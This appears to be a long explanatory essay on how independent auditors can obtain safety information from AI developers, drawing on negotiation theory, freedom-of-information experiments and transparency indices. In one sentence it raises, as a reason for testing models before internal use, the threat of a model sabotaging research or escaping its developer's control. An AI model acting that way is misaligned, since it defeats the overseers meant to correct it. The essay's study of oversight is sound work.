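Brundage and colleagues called the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought that existing practice reached AAL-1 at most, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

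The levels link what an auditor may say to the access it had. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it tested a model through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A developer that refuses interviews and logs can still have an audit, but must accept the weaker AAL-1 statement. The auditor then has less need to argue over whether the refusal is reasonable.

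Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and carelessness, but the auditor still assumes to some degree that the developer is not deceiving it. Auditors can reliably detect deception only at AAL-3 and above, which requires far more cooperation from the developer. The developers whose statements least deserve trust are therefore likely to be the ones that refuse such an audit.

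A developer can also reject the standard itself. It might object that auditors helped to write it, as it might with the AEF-1 conditions. Fisher and Ury advise asking the other side which standard it would prefer, and why. The developer's own published safety policy is a good candidate, since the developer would find it hard to call its own promises unfair. A rival's practice is another option. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that major companies differ widely in the access they grant, so an auditor can often point to a competitor that has already agreed to something similar.

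Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are in a weaker position to object. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But the code does not define "sufficient", so a developer can accept the standard and still argue over what it means.

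If the developer accepts no standard at all, the auditor can decline to sign, or sign a weaker conclusion and explain why in a statement of limits. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite financial auditing standards as precedents, but these are milder than "adverse inference" suggests. Under ISA 705, the international standard they cite, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies their opinion or declines to give one, without concluding that the accounts are false. Declining still hurts a listed company, because lenders and stock exchanges expect a clean opinion. An AI developer will mind much less unless customers, insurers or governments come to expect one too.

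### A worked example

Whether two parties can agree depends on what each can get without the other. In *Three Cheers for Teaching Distributive Bargaining*, Wheeler imagines a seller who will accept no less than $75 for an item and a buyer who will pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so this range is their bargaining zone. Each party's limit depends on its no-deal alternative. If another shop offered the buyer the same item for $70, the buyer would pay this seller no more than that, and the zone would disappear.

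The same reasoning works for access. Suppose that an auditor needs 60% of the evidence it has requested to support its conclusion, and would rather publish nothing than sign with less. A credible report is worth 30 to the developer, in arbitrary units, because it reassures customers. Every percentage point of evidence that the developer hands over also costs it 0.75 in leak risk. If it hands over a%, its gain is

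30 − 0.75a,

which falls to zero at a = 40. The developer will offer at most 40%, the auditor needs at least 60%, and the talks fail even though both would like a report.

Now the auditor offers to read everything on site, which cuts the developer's loss to 0.4 per point and makes its gain 30 − 0.4a. This creates a bargaining zone between 60% and 75% without either side abandoning its interests. The developer gains 6 at 60% and only breaks even at 75%, so the two sides still have to negotiate a figure within that range.

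Suppose instead that the developer knows the audit will reveal something bad, and that publication of the finding will cost it 40. Its gain from on-site review is then

30 − 40 − 0.4a,

which is negative even when a is close to zero. No amount of access is acceptable. If refusing also has a cost, such as a lost government contract, the developer will compare the two. At 60% access it loses 10 + 24 = 34, so it will agree only if refusing costs it more than 34.

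| Situation | Developer's gain at 60% access | Most access it accepts if refusing is free | Cost of refusing needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor takes copies, no bad finding | −15 | 40% | More than 15 |
| On-site review, no bad finding | +6 | 75% | None |
| Auditor takes copies, bad finding | −55 | None | More than 55 |
| On-site review, bad finding | −34 | None | More than 34 |
| No leak risk at all, bad finding | −10 | None | More than 10 |

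When the finding is bad, good confidentiality terms cannot produce agreement on their own, but they reduce the pressure needed from more than 55 to more than 34. Pressure from a large customer might therefore work on a developer that has been offered on-site review but fail on one that has been asked for copies. The example generously assumes that the developer still earns the full benefit of 30 from a report containing bad news. Without that benefit, the pressure needed would be more than 64.

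Developers often don't know what an audit will find. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance of a bad finding. On-site review at 60% access then has an expected value of 30 − 24 − 8 = −2, so the developer refuses. If better security cut the expected loss from leaks from 0.4 to 0.36 per percentage point of access, the expected value would rise to +0.4 and the developer would accept. This developer fears both leaks and a bad finding, but it could truthfully say that leaks were the obstacle.

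### Testing a stated reason

The example suggests a way to test whether a developer is protecting a secret or protecting itself from the finding. The auditor removes the developer's stated reason for refusing and sees whether it still refuses. With no leak risk, the developer with nothing bad to hide gains 30 from a report and agrees to full access, while the developer with the bad finding loses 10 and still refuses. Both had blamed leaks, so the auditor could not tell them apart until it offered to prevent leaks.

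An auditor can begin by asking whether the developer would disclose the information if its objection were resolved. A developer that says yes will find it awkward to raise a new objection later. One that says no has admitted to having another reason, which the auditor can ask about. Letting the developer draft the protections for the information also helps, because the developer cannot then credibly call them inadequate.

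Another approach is to ask for information that the developer's stated reason for refusing doesn't cover. A developer that fears its test methods will leak can still share the scores. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could label each version of a model with an arbitrary code, which would reveal nothing about its design but would let an auditor confirm that the version it tested was the version on sale. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse such a code. Bucknall and colleagues mention a more worrying possible reason, that a developer may want to submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one.

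An auditor should also look at what the developer has disclosed in the past. If it published its scores on a biological weapons test for three models and then cited security when asked for the fourth model's, it should be able to explain what changed. There may be a good reason, since the same kind of detail can be more dangerous to disclose about a more capable model.

Continued refusal is evidence of a hidden reason, but it does not prove that the reason is a bad finding. The auditor may not have removed the stated reason as fully as it thinks. If the proposed protections reduce the leak cost only from 0.75 to 0.55 per point, the developer will offer at most 54.5% and still refuse the 60% the auditor needs, even though leaks are its only concern. A security chief who has read about enclaves that work only on small systems has good reason to doubt that they would protect a large one.

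A developer may also have an innocent reason that it would rather not mention. Its staff may be too busy, or it may fear that ten other auditors will ask for the same access. It may have little to gain. If a report is worth 5 instead of 30, the developer will accept only 12.5% even on site, and its refusal shows that few customers care about audits. A company also cannot legally disclose some reasons, such as a secret government request.

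Suppose that of 100 developers that refuse to disclose, 50 are protecting a secret and 50 are hiding a finding. The auditor makes each a good offer. Perhaps 15 of the first group still refuse, for the reasons above, along with 45 of the second. Of the 60 that still refuse, 45 are hiding a finding, so the probability that a refusing developer is hiding one has risen from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, but in general, continued refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden finding when the offer is so good that few developers protecting a secret would turn it down, and almost no evidence when the offer is vague or insulting.

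A developer that agrees to an audit may still have a problem to hide. If it would lose only 20 from the finding and the report is worth 30 to it, it would accept once the leak risk was gone. It might also agree in principle and then narrow the scope until the audit no longer covers the problem. The auditor should judge the offer by what the developer hands over.

### Interests, rights and power

In *Getting Disputes Resolved* (1988), Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg, who had studied disputes in coal mines, distinguished three ways of settling a dispute. The parties can reconcile their interests, determine who has the better claim under a law, contract or accepted norm, or find out who can impose greater costs on the other. Ury, Brett and Goldberg argued that reconciling interests usually costs less than contesting rights, which usually costs less than a struggle for power. They counted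 lasting resentment and repeated disputes as costs, along with time and money.

On-site review and cooling-off periods appeal to a developer's interests. An auditor who cites the EU code against a signatory appeals to rights. A government that refuses to buy unaudited models uses power, and so does a developer that threatens to give its next audit to a more accommodating auditor. Most auditors have little power of their own while audits remain voluntary, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal requirement could give them too much and force developers to accept arrangements that endanger their models' security.

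Ury, Brett and Goldberg thought that reconciling interests could not settle every dispute. Sometimes one party will not negotiate until a lawsuit or a strike forces it to, and sometimes the two sides' interests are too far apart. They also recognised that some disputes raise public questions that a private settlement should not decide. This concern is especially strong for audits, because a developer and an auditor could agree on a confidential review that protects the developer's secrets, pays the auditor and gives the public no information. Both would prefer this to no deal, so the negotiation would count as a success by the usual measure, even though the people exposed to the model's risks had no part in it.

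Brundage and colleagues' proposals would bring in some of those absent parties. They want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and to require leading developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. In the worked example, both measures would give the developer more to lose by refusing. An auditor that can rely on these measures does not have to threaten the developer, whose permission it may need again in six months.

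### White's objection

In 1984 the law professor James White reviewed *Getting to Yes* for the Journal of Legal Education. According to the blog post *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, he objected that the book leaves out what really happens in negotiation, which is that people divide up value. A buyer and seller may invent clever terms, but eventually they have to agree on a price, and every dollar one gains comes from the other. By the post's account, Fisher replied, roughly, that he wrote about the world as he wished it to be.

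This is a reasonable defence of a book of advice, a kind of writing Fisher had to defend at other times too. According to the tribute in the Harvard Law Review, people sometimes dismissed him for giving prescriptions to a mass audience instead of producing grand theory for scholars. But the reply does not help a negotiator whose opponent does not want to behave as Fisher hoped. *The False Promise of Principled Negotiations* (Martínez Reyes, 2014) likewise contends that the method is not the all-purpose strategy that the book promotes. The blog post takes a middle view, borrowed from the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius, that every negotiator has to create value and also claim a share of it. It treats objective standards and the no-deal alternative as ways to claim value, so *Getting to Yes* offers more help with hard bargaining than White's complaint might suggest.

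White's point applies to the developer and auditor who have to choose a figure between 60% and 75%. More access for one means more risk for the other, and goodwill doesn't change that. Still, both prefer any figure in that range to no deal. A developer with a bad finding is in a harder position than White's buyer and seller because there is no such range. The auditor wants the public to know about the finding, and the developer loses 40 if it does.

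A follower of Fisher would ask whether the 40 is fixed. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give developers time to correct problems before the results appear. A company will usually suffer less if it announces a fault together with the repair than if the fault appears in the news before it is repaired. In the example, on-site review at 60% becomes acceptable if the cost of the finding falls below 6. A delay of a few weeks might lower the cost that far for a weak safeguard that engineers can replace, and the public would still learn what had been wrong. The delay would lower it much less for a finding that executives had seen a failed test and released the model anyway, because no later repair changes what they did.

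## Experiments on silence and on ways of asking

Researchers have tested parts of both theories, though not on AI developers. In laboratory experiments, they have tested whether people treat silence as bad news. In field experiments, they have sent nearly identical requests to dozens or thousands of public bodies, randomly varying a few sentences, and recorded which ones answered.

### Whether people distrust silence

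In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a simple two-player game. A sender has private information and can show it to a receiver or withhold it. The receiver then has to act on whatever the sender has shown. In theory, senders should end up disclosing everything. In the experiment, they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

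Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Receivers thought that silent senders had better information than they really had, and acted on that belief, so they were not merely careless. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and correlated closely with how much each sender withheld. Senders seem to have kept quiet because they correctly expected to get away with it.

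The senders in the game had few innocent reasons for silence, since they had no trade secrets to guard and could not have skipped a test. An AI developer can usually give at least one of these reasons, so the public may well give it even more benefit of the doubt than the players gave each other.

The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Suppose the public assumes that silent developers have an average safety score of 50, when the true average is 25. People can learn to guess lower only if the hidden scores come out. Players in a laboratory can go through many rounds in an afternoon, but the public seldom learns what a silent developer withheld, and may have to wait years for a lawsuit or a former employee to reveal it.

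An auditor could supply some of the missing feedback by keeping a public record of past refusals and what later emerged about each. When an audit's statement of limits shows that something is missing, readers could use the record to see what such gaps have usually contained. The record would have to include the refusals that turned out to be harmless, or readers would learn to be too suspicious.

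A more sceptical public will change a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects the scepticism. A large customer could make its scepticism clear by stating in its purchasing rules that it treats a missing test result as a failed test. Insurers and regulators may need less feedback than the game's players did, because they regularly deal with withheld information, but no such professionals played against the companies they deal with.

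### Citing a legal right

Freedom of information laws give people a right to request records from public bodies. Worthy, John and Vannoni, in *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, tested whether invoking that right works better than simply asking. In June 2015 they emailed 4,312 English parish and town councils, the lowest tier of local government, which often depend on a part-time clerk. Writing on behalf of a campaign group called Making Parishes Better Places, they asked each council to send a list of its councillors and their responsibilities and to make the list public.

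About half the councils, chosen at random, received an email labelled as a freedom of information request, which public bodies must by law answer within 20 working days. The others received an informal version stating that it was not such a request. Of the councils that received the legal request, 438 (20.4%) replied, compared with 199 (9.2%) of those that received the informal one. About 9.4% of councils supplied the list in response to the legal request, compared with 3.1% for the informal one.

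The legal request roughly doubled the replies and tripled the useful ones, but four in five councils still did not reply. Worthy and colleagues sent each council only one email, and some may have gone to junk folders. They suspect that many clerks had more pressing work. An auditor who gets no answer to a first email should probably send a second before drawing conclusions from the silence.

Worthy and colleagues were struck that the legal request also led more councils to publish the list, which the law did not require. They took this as a sign that officials support openness in principle. But the rates were 1.6% with the legal request and 0.3% without it, or about 34 councils against 7, and these counts include councils whose list was already public.

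Two of the three researchers later helped to repeat the experiment in the Netherlands, which produced better evidence on this point. They and their Dutch colleagues wrote to every municipality, and the final sample contained 389. This time 89% replied to the legal request and 65% to the informal one. Among municipalities that had no organisation chart online beforehand, 33% published one after a legal request and 12% after an informal one. The English informal letter had said that it was not a freedom of information request, which might have put clerks off replying. The Dutch letter left that sentence out, and the legal request still did better.

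The legal request raised the reply rate by 25 percentage points in the Netherlands and 11 in England, though it multiplied replies by only 1.4 in the Netherlands and by 2.2 in England. The difference between the two countries was larger than either effect. Dutch municipalities answered an informal letter three times as often as English parishes answered a legal demand. Dutch municipalities are much larger and have professional staff, and the letters came by post, so wording is only one of several things that affect whether a request gets an answer.

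The researchers in both countries asked for something harmless that the recipient could easily find. Worthy and colleagues describe two other experiments with higher stakes. David Lewis and Abby Wood sent 132 US federal agencies one innocuous question and one potentially sensitive one, and found the agencies far more responsive to similar questions from the congressional committee that oversees them. In India, Leonid Peisakhin found that using a right-to-information request to speed up voter registration was "almost as effective as bribery", because officials feared that ignoring it would hurt their careers. Both results suggest that a legal right works best when officials expect consequences for ignoring it.

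### Friendly and threatening letters

David Cuillier, a journalism professor at the University of Arizona, tested the tone of requests in two experiments, described in *Honey v. vinegar* (2010). Public bodies received randomly assigned versions of a letter from a journalist. The friendly version was deferential, almost apologetic. The threatening version cited the public records law and ended by hinting at a lawsuit. Some school districts received a neutral version instead. The table gives the figures from the Student Press Law Center's *Need public records?* (2010).

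| Recipients and request | Friendly | Neutral | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 police agencies in Arizona: seven years of reports on the use of force (share that sent any records) | 4% | not used | 14% |
| 219 school districts in Arizona: contracts of superintendents and head football coaches (share that complied) | 51% | 50% | 74% |

The Student Press Law Center, which gives legal help to student journalists, had an interest in the outcome because the threatening letter came from its template. Cuillier says, more cautiously, that the letter led to "slightly higher response rates", lower copying fees and faster replies.

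The school result is fairly solid. If the three groups were equal in size, a gap as large as the one between 51% and 74% would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries. The police result is weaker. If the two groups were equal in size, about two agencies sent records after a friendly letter and about seven after a threatening one, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in six.

The police agencies were no slower to reply than the schools. In both experiments 58% of recipients answered, but most of the police agencies that answered sent no records. Counting replies can make an organisation look much more open than it is, especially when the records are bulky or embarrassing. Auditors face the same problem with a developer that answers every email promptly but never sends the logs.

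According to the Student Press Law Center, Cuillier has several explanations for why the threatening letter worked better. One is that staff pass such letters straight to the legal department, where somebody knows what the law requires and what the penalties are. If so, the letter worked more by reaching someone who understood that the agency had to comply than by frightening the recipient.

The friendly letter did make agencies more helpful to the person who sent it. This may matter little to a journalist who wants one contract, but an auditor who will spend six weeks asking a developer's engineers where things are kept needs their help every day. The Student Press Law Center itself advises starting with a polite phone call or visit when the request is urgent and the publication often deals with the agency, since a formal letter can put an agency on the defensive and slow it down.

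Other researchers have described Cuillier's findings as the opposite. *Transparency by Conformity* (Wallach, ben-Aaron and colleagues, 2017) cites a book he wrote with Charles Davis as finding that friendly requests are more effective than threatening ones. This is hard to reconcile with his experiments, unless "effective" means helpful behaviour. In an interview for MuckRock's *Requester's Voice*, Cuillier said his experiments showed that agencies are much more likely to hand over records when a requester points out the law and the consequences of breaking it. He also warned against threatening to sue unless the requester is prepared to do so.

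Cuillier's experiments compare politeness with legal pressure. They do not test Fisher and Ury's advice to appeal to the other side's interests, which means finding out why it objects and offering terms that meet the objection. The friendly letter was deferential, but neither it nor the others offered, for instance, to accept the police reports with the names removed.

### Telling officials what their peers have done

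Fisher and Ury list precedent as one of their objective standards, and Wallach, ben-Aaron and colleagues tested a request that relied on it. They first asked 40 of North Carolina's 100 counties for three months of official emails, and eight complied. They then wrote to the other 60, telling half of them that a number of counties had already fulfilled the request and naming the eight.

Collins reports in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent* that 35% of the counties that received the list of names released their emails, compared with 21% of the others. The counties with the list also responded a few days earlier on average. The 21% is close to the 20% who complied in the first batch, which suggests that the counties without the list behaved normally. But with 30 counties in each group, the difference is only four or five counties, and on a simple comparison,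 chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Wallach and colleagues nevertheless concluded that knowing about peers affected both the speed of the first response and the rate of complete fulfilment.

*Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?* (Moy 2020) found the reverse in a much larger experiment, which sent open records requests to 1,400 mayors' offices across all 50 US states. Reminding mayors of officials' duty to be transparent had no detectable effect. Mayors whose requests invoked their peers were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to respond. Researchers in Slovakia likewise found that a moral appeal to local governments had no effect, while labelling the request as an official one under the law improved the chances of a response.

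Moy had more than twenty times as many recipients as the North Carolina experiment, so on numbers alone his result deserves more weight. But the two peer messages probably worked in different ways. Moy based his on the idea that people change their behaviour when their peers might disapprove of them. The North Carolina letter named nearby counties that had released the same records under the same state law. Bruce Desmarais, one of the researchers, told Collins that some officials may not know whether they are legally allowed to release a record, and that the effect was stronger in counties bordering one of the eight. Such officials may be reassured by a precedent but only annoyed by a hint of disapproval. Nobody has tested the two messages against each other, so this remains a guess.

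If it is right, an auditor should tell a developer exactly what a rival disclosed, to whom and under what protections, without suggesting that the developer is falling behind. Wallach and colleagues advise making requests one after another, so that each can mention the ones already fulfilled. They also advise trying different wordings, which seems wise given Moy's result.

### Answering threats with threats

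A letter-writing experiment ends when the recipient replies or fails to, but an auditor and a developer may argue for months, each responding to what the other said last. Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998) studied this kind of back-and-forth in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*. Jeanne Brett and two colleagues had earlier distinguished between interests, rights and power as ways of settling disputes.

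Brett and colleagues studied negotiators who answer one contentious message with another, such as a legal claim with a counterclaim or a threat with a threat. The larger the share of these exchanges in a negotiation, the more extreme and one-sided the outcome tended to be. They also tested three strategies for breaking this cycle, and found that negotiators could stop it by changing how they communicated. The first finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that the quarrelling caused the one-sided deals, since people who are already losing badly may also quarrel more.

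Cuillier's results, in which threats produced more records, seem to conflict with this, but the threatening letters went to school districts, which have little to threaten in return and whose obligations are already settled by law. A developer can respond to an auditor's threat by ending the auditor's access or hiring someone else. If an exchange of threats leads to a one-sided result, it is more likely to favor the developer, which has the better alternative if there is no deal.

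Suppose a developer's lawyer warns that publishing a draft report would breach the confidentiality agreement. The auditor could reply that it will publish anyway and let a court decide, or it could ask which sentences the lawyer considers confidential, and why. If the lawyer names three numbers, the auditor can probably publish the report without them. If the lawyer objects to the whole conclusion, the auditor can still protest publicly.

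### From public bodies to AI developers

No published experiment seems to have varied how people ask AI developers, or other companies, for safety information. Any lesson for auditors has to come from experiments on parish clerks, police forces and mayors, and on players in a game.

Citing a legal right increases disclosure. This is the strongest and best replicated result, but also the hardest to apply to AI developers. The English and Dutch requests were backed by statutes that set a deadline and allowed appeals. A private auditor can write an equally formal letter, but if it cites only a norm that the developer never accepted, it is closer to the reminder of public duty that had no effect on the mayors in Moy's study. The auditor has a stronger position if it can cite something binding, such as a commitment the developer has signed or a regulator's power to demand the same documents.

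If threatening letters worked because they reached a lawyer who knew that the agency had to comply, the same letter could backfire with an AI developer. It would reach a lawyer who knows that the company does not have to comply, and who may tell the engineers to stop talking to the auditor. Cuillier's warning about empty threats applies even more here, since an auditor with no right to sue can never carry out a threat to sue. The auditor can, however, always keep a promise to publish a statement of limits, unless it has signed away the right to do so.

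The stakes also differ, because none of these experiments involved a document that could help a competitor or lower a share price. A parish council loses nothing by naming its councillors, and the police reports, though they could embarrass an agency, were records the public had a legal right to see. The low yield from the police suggests that wording matters less as the material becomes more sensitive.

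The effect of precedent is harder to predict. The few leading developers follow one another closely, so a rival's disclosure would be at least as visible to them as a neighbouring county's was in North Carolina. But unlike counties, developers compete for customers, and one that sees a rival publish something useful may decide to use it and stay silent itself. Precedent should therefore work best for material that is awkward to release but of little use to competitors, such as the number of safety incidents in a year.

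The small number of developers also makes a proper experiment difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 35%, as reported in North Carolina, researchers would need about 157 recipients in each group, or more than 300 in all. They could get that many by writing to companies that build products on other firms' models, although such companies have less to disclose. With the leading developers, an auditor could randomise within its own requests. If it asks eight developers for 40 items each, it could attach a precedent to a random half of the items and see whether developers supply those more often. But the same lawyer might decide on all 40 of a developer's items at once. The answers would then not be independent, and the experiment would provide less evidence than 320 independent answers would.

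## Counts of what AI developers disclose by choice

Two groups of researchers regularly send the leading AI developers a long list of questions and publish the answers. Other researchers have counted published safety results, or compared how long outside testers get with a model before its release. These counts show fairly clearly which subjects developers avoid. The reasons are harder to establish, because a developer that leaves a question blank may be hiding the answer, may not know it, or may not have bothered to answer.

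### A hundred questions about each model

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) divided transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Of its indicators, 34 concern the data, computing and labour used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it.

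The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025 and gave those that agreed to take part four weeks to report on every indicator. Seven did so, whereas 14 of the 19 companies contacted in 2024 had sent a report. In 2025, the researchers also wrote reports for six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each report separately and agreed on 89% of the points. Each company then had a week to object or disclose more.

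| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but much of the drop came from changes in the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some became stricter. For example, a vague description of a model's abilities earned a point in 2024, but in 2025 the company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The index also added four companies, which all scored below average. The average for the eight companies in the table fell by only 6 points, from 53 to 47.

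Some of the decline was real, because several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, and Meta gave the type of chip it used but no longer the number.

The scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. To see whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require something public, such as a change log, which the researchers could have found without the company's help. The gap on these was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5. A low total for a company that did not take part therefore partly reflects its unwillingness to write a report.

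### The subjects developers avoid

Companies earned 69% of the available points on their acceptable-use policies and the same share on how they release models. They earned 32% on risks, 26% on computing, 25% on usage and 15% on the properties of their training data. This is roughly what we would expect if companies stay silent when disclosure would hurt them more than silence. Terms of use, which every company published, reveal no secrets and can help a company in court. Details of data and computing could help a rival, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about computing for the models that probably used the most.

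IBM is the obvious exception. It earned all 34 points for data, computing and other resources, and disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter more than its circumstances, but IBM's circumstances are also unusual. Its customers are businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model, and a $10 million model probably contains fewer secrets worth copying than one that cost hundreds of millions. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, though OpenAI might lose more by doing the same.

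The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This undermines the excuse of a company that declined to take part, which told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such companies.

The testing results are better evidence of whether developers withhold information to protect trade secrets or to avoid the consequences of what they find. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. A test score reveals little about how a company built its model, whether the test measures mathematics or deception, so trade secrecy does not explain the difference well. High capability scores help sell a product, while Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks can invite lawsuits. The comparison is not conclusive, because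 some of the other nine companies may have run no risk tests, and publishing some results, such as those on biological weapons, could be dangerous.

Companies now explain more often why they don't disclose something. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, which gives an auditor little information. Google gave more specific reasons, saying that details of training data could help attackers poison the data, that computing figures could help competitors reconstruct its methods, and that the industry had no standard way to report environmental impact.

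An auditor can test reasons like these. A developer worried about poisoning could still publish the proportion of each language in its data, which would be of little use to an attacker, but Google earned no points for the properties of its data. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data across the industry, but they do not report Google giving this reason. Google also withholds its training compute even though it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring it, so a missing standard is not always what prevents disclosure.

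### How long outsiders get to test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the main source of comparable figures on outside testing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. It also emailed the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Five of eight companies replied for the previous edition, in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Since then, Meta has started replying and xAI has stopped.

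Even the companies that replied skipped questions. The table combines their answers with what the institute found in public documents. The times are the longest periods of continuous access that any one outside tester had before release.

| Company | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Deepest access described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 2–3 weeks | GPT-5.5: 2–3 weeks | A version without safety training or filters, with its chain of thought |
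| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 3–5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2–3 weeks | A version with safety filters off |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: not given | Claude Opus 4.7: not given | An unreleased version, with its full chain of thought |
| Meta | Llama 4: no testing mentioned | Muse Spark: not given | A version without safety training or filters |
| xAI | Grok 4: more than 5 weeks, testers unnamed | Grok 4.1: no testing mentioned | None described |
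| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: not given | GLM 5: no outside testing | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No testing mentioned | No testing mentioned | None described |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published evaluations and found that the time testers got with a model ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The review aimed to classify the arrangements and did not count how common each one was, so the range doesn't show how long testers typically got.

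The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Both companies that gave a figure in 2026 reported less time than that. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer tests can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

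The figures in the table probably overstate how long testers usually get, since they cover only the tester given the most time. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is two to three weeks, but the company later gave SecureBio four days with Astra. xAI's five weeks would be the longest, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without knowing who did the testing. Google's apparent decline may be justified, since a smaller update may need less testing, and Google told the Future of Life Institute that it did not consider Gemini 3.1 Pro a new flagship model under its safety framework.

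The timing of outside tests matters as well as the length, because a model that can sabotage research or escape its developer's control could do so before any customer sees it. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff had begun using the model widely, while Meta said its outside tests came before such use.

Outside evaluators' access to models was worse a few years ago. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, surveyed outside testing and concluded that evaluators had little access before release.

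### Late and missing safety documents

Some developers have released a model before publishing information about its safety. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Many people used each model in its first weeks without a model card to help them decide whether to trust it.

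Both companies had published cards for their newer models by June 2026, but the cards had gaps. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not say whether outsiders had tested the model, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the card did not mention them. Google said it gives more detail in its fuller reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

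Meta, by contrast, has begun to disclose more. It never released a technical report for Llama 4, as Wan and colleagues noted, but it published a safety and preparedness report for Muse Spark in 2026.

OpenAI is usually one of the more forthcoming companies on safety testing, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that it had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A complaint like this is easier to judge than a general charge of secrecy because the company has said in advance what it will publish.

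The largest count of safety results covers Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch.

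The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* explains that SemiAnalysis required a specific result for a named model and ignored general claims that a company had tested for safety. That rule is sensible, but the count gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% does not show how far behind the Chinese ones are. Chinese rules also require security assessments before some AI services launch, so a regulator may hold evidence the public has never seen.

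### What a blank means

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. It relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Its questionnaire helps somewhat by letting companies state that they don't follow a practice. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no outside testing for its model, whereas DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not disclose whether they had.

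Z.ai gained little from its candour, receiving the same F for risk assessment as the other three. The grade may be fair, since a company that commissions no outside tests is not assessing its risks well. But if a company gets the same grade for answering no as for leaving the answer blank, it has little reason to admit that it did not test. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad results because outsiders are unsure who has tested. An index could reduce that doubt by scoring separately whether a company ran a test and whether it published the result.

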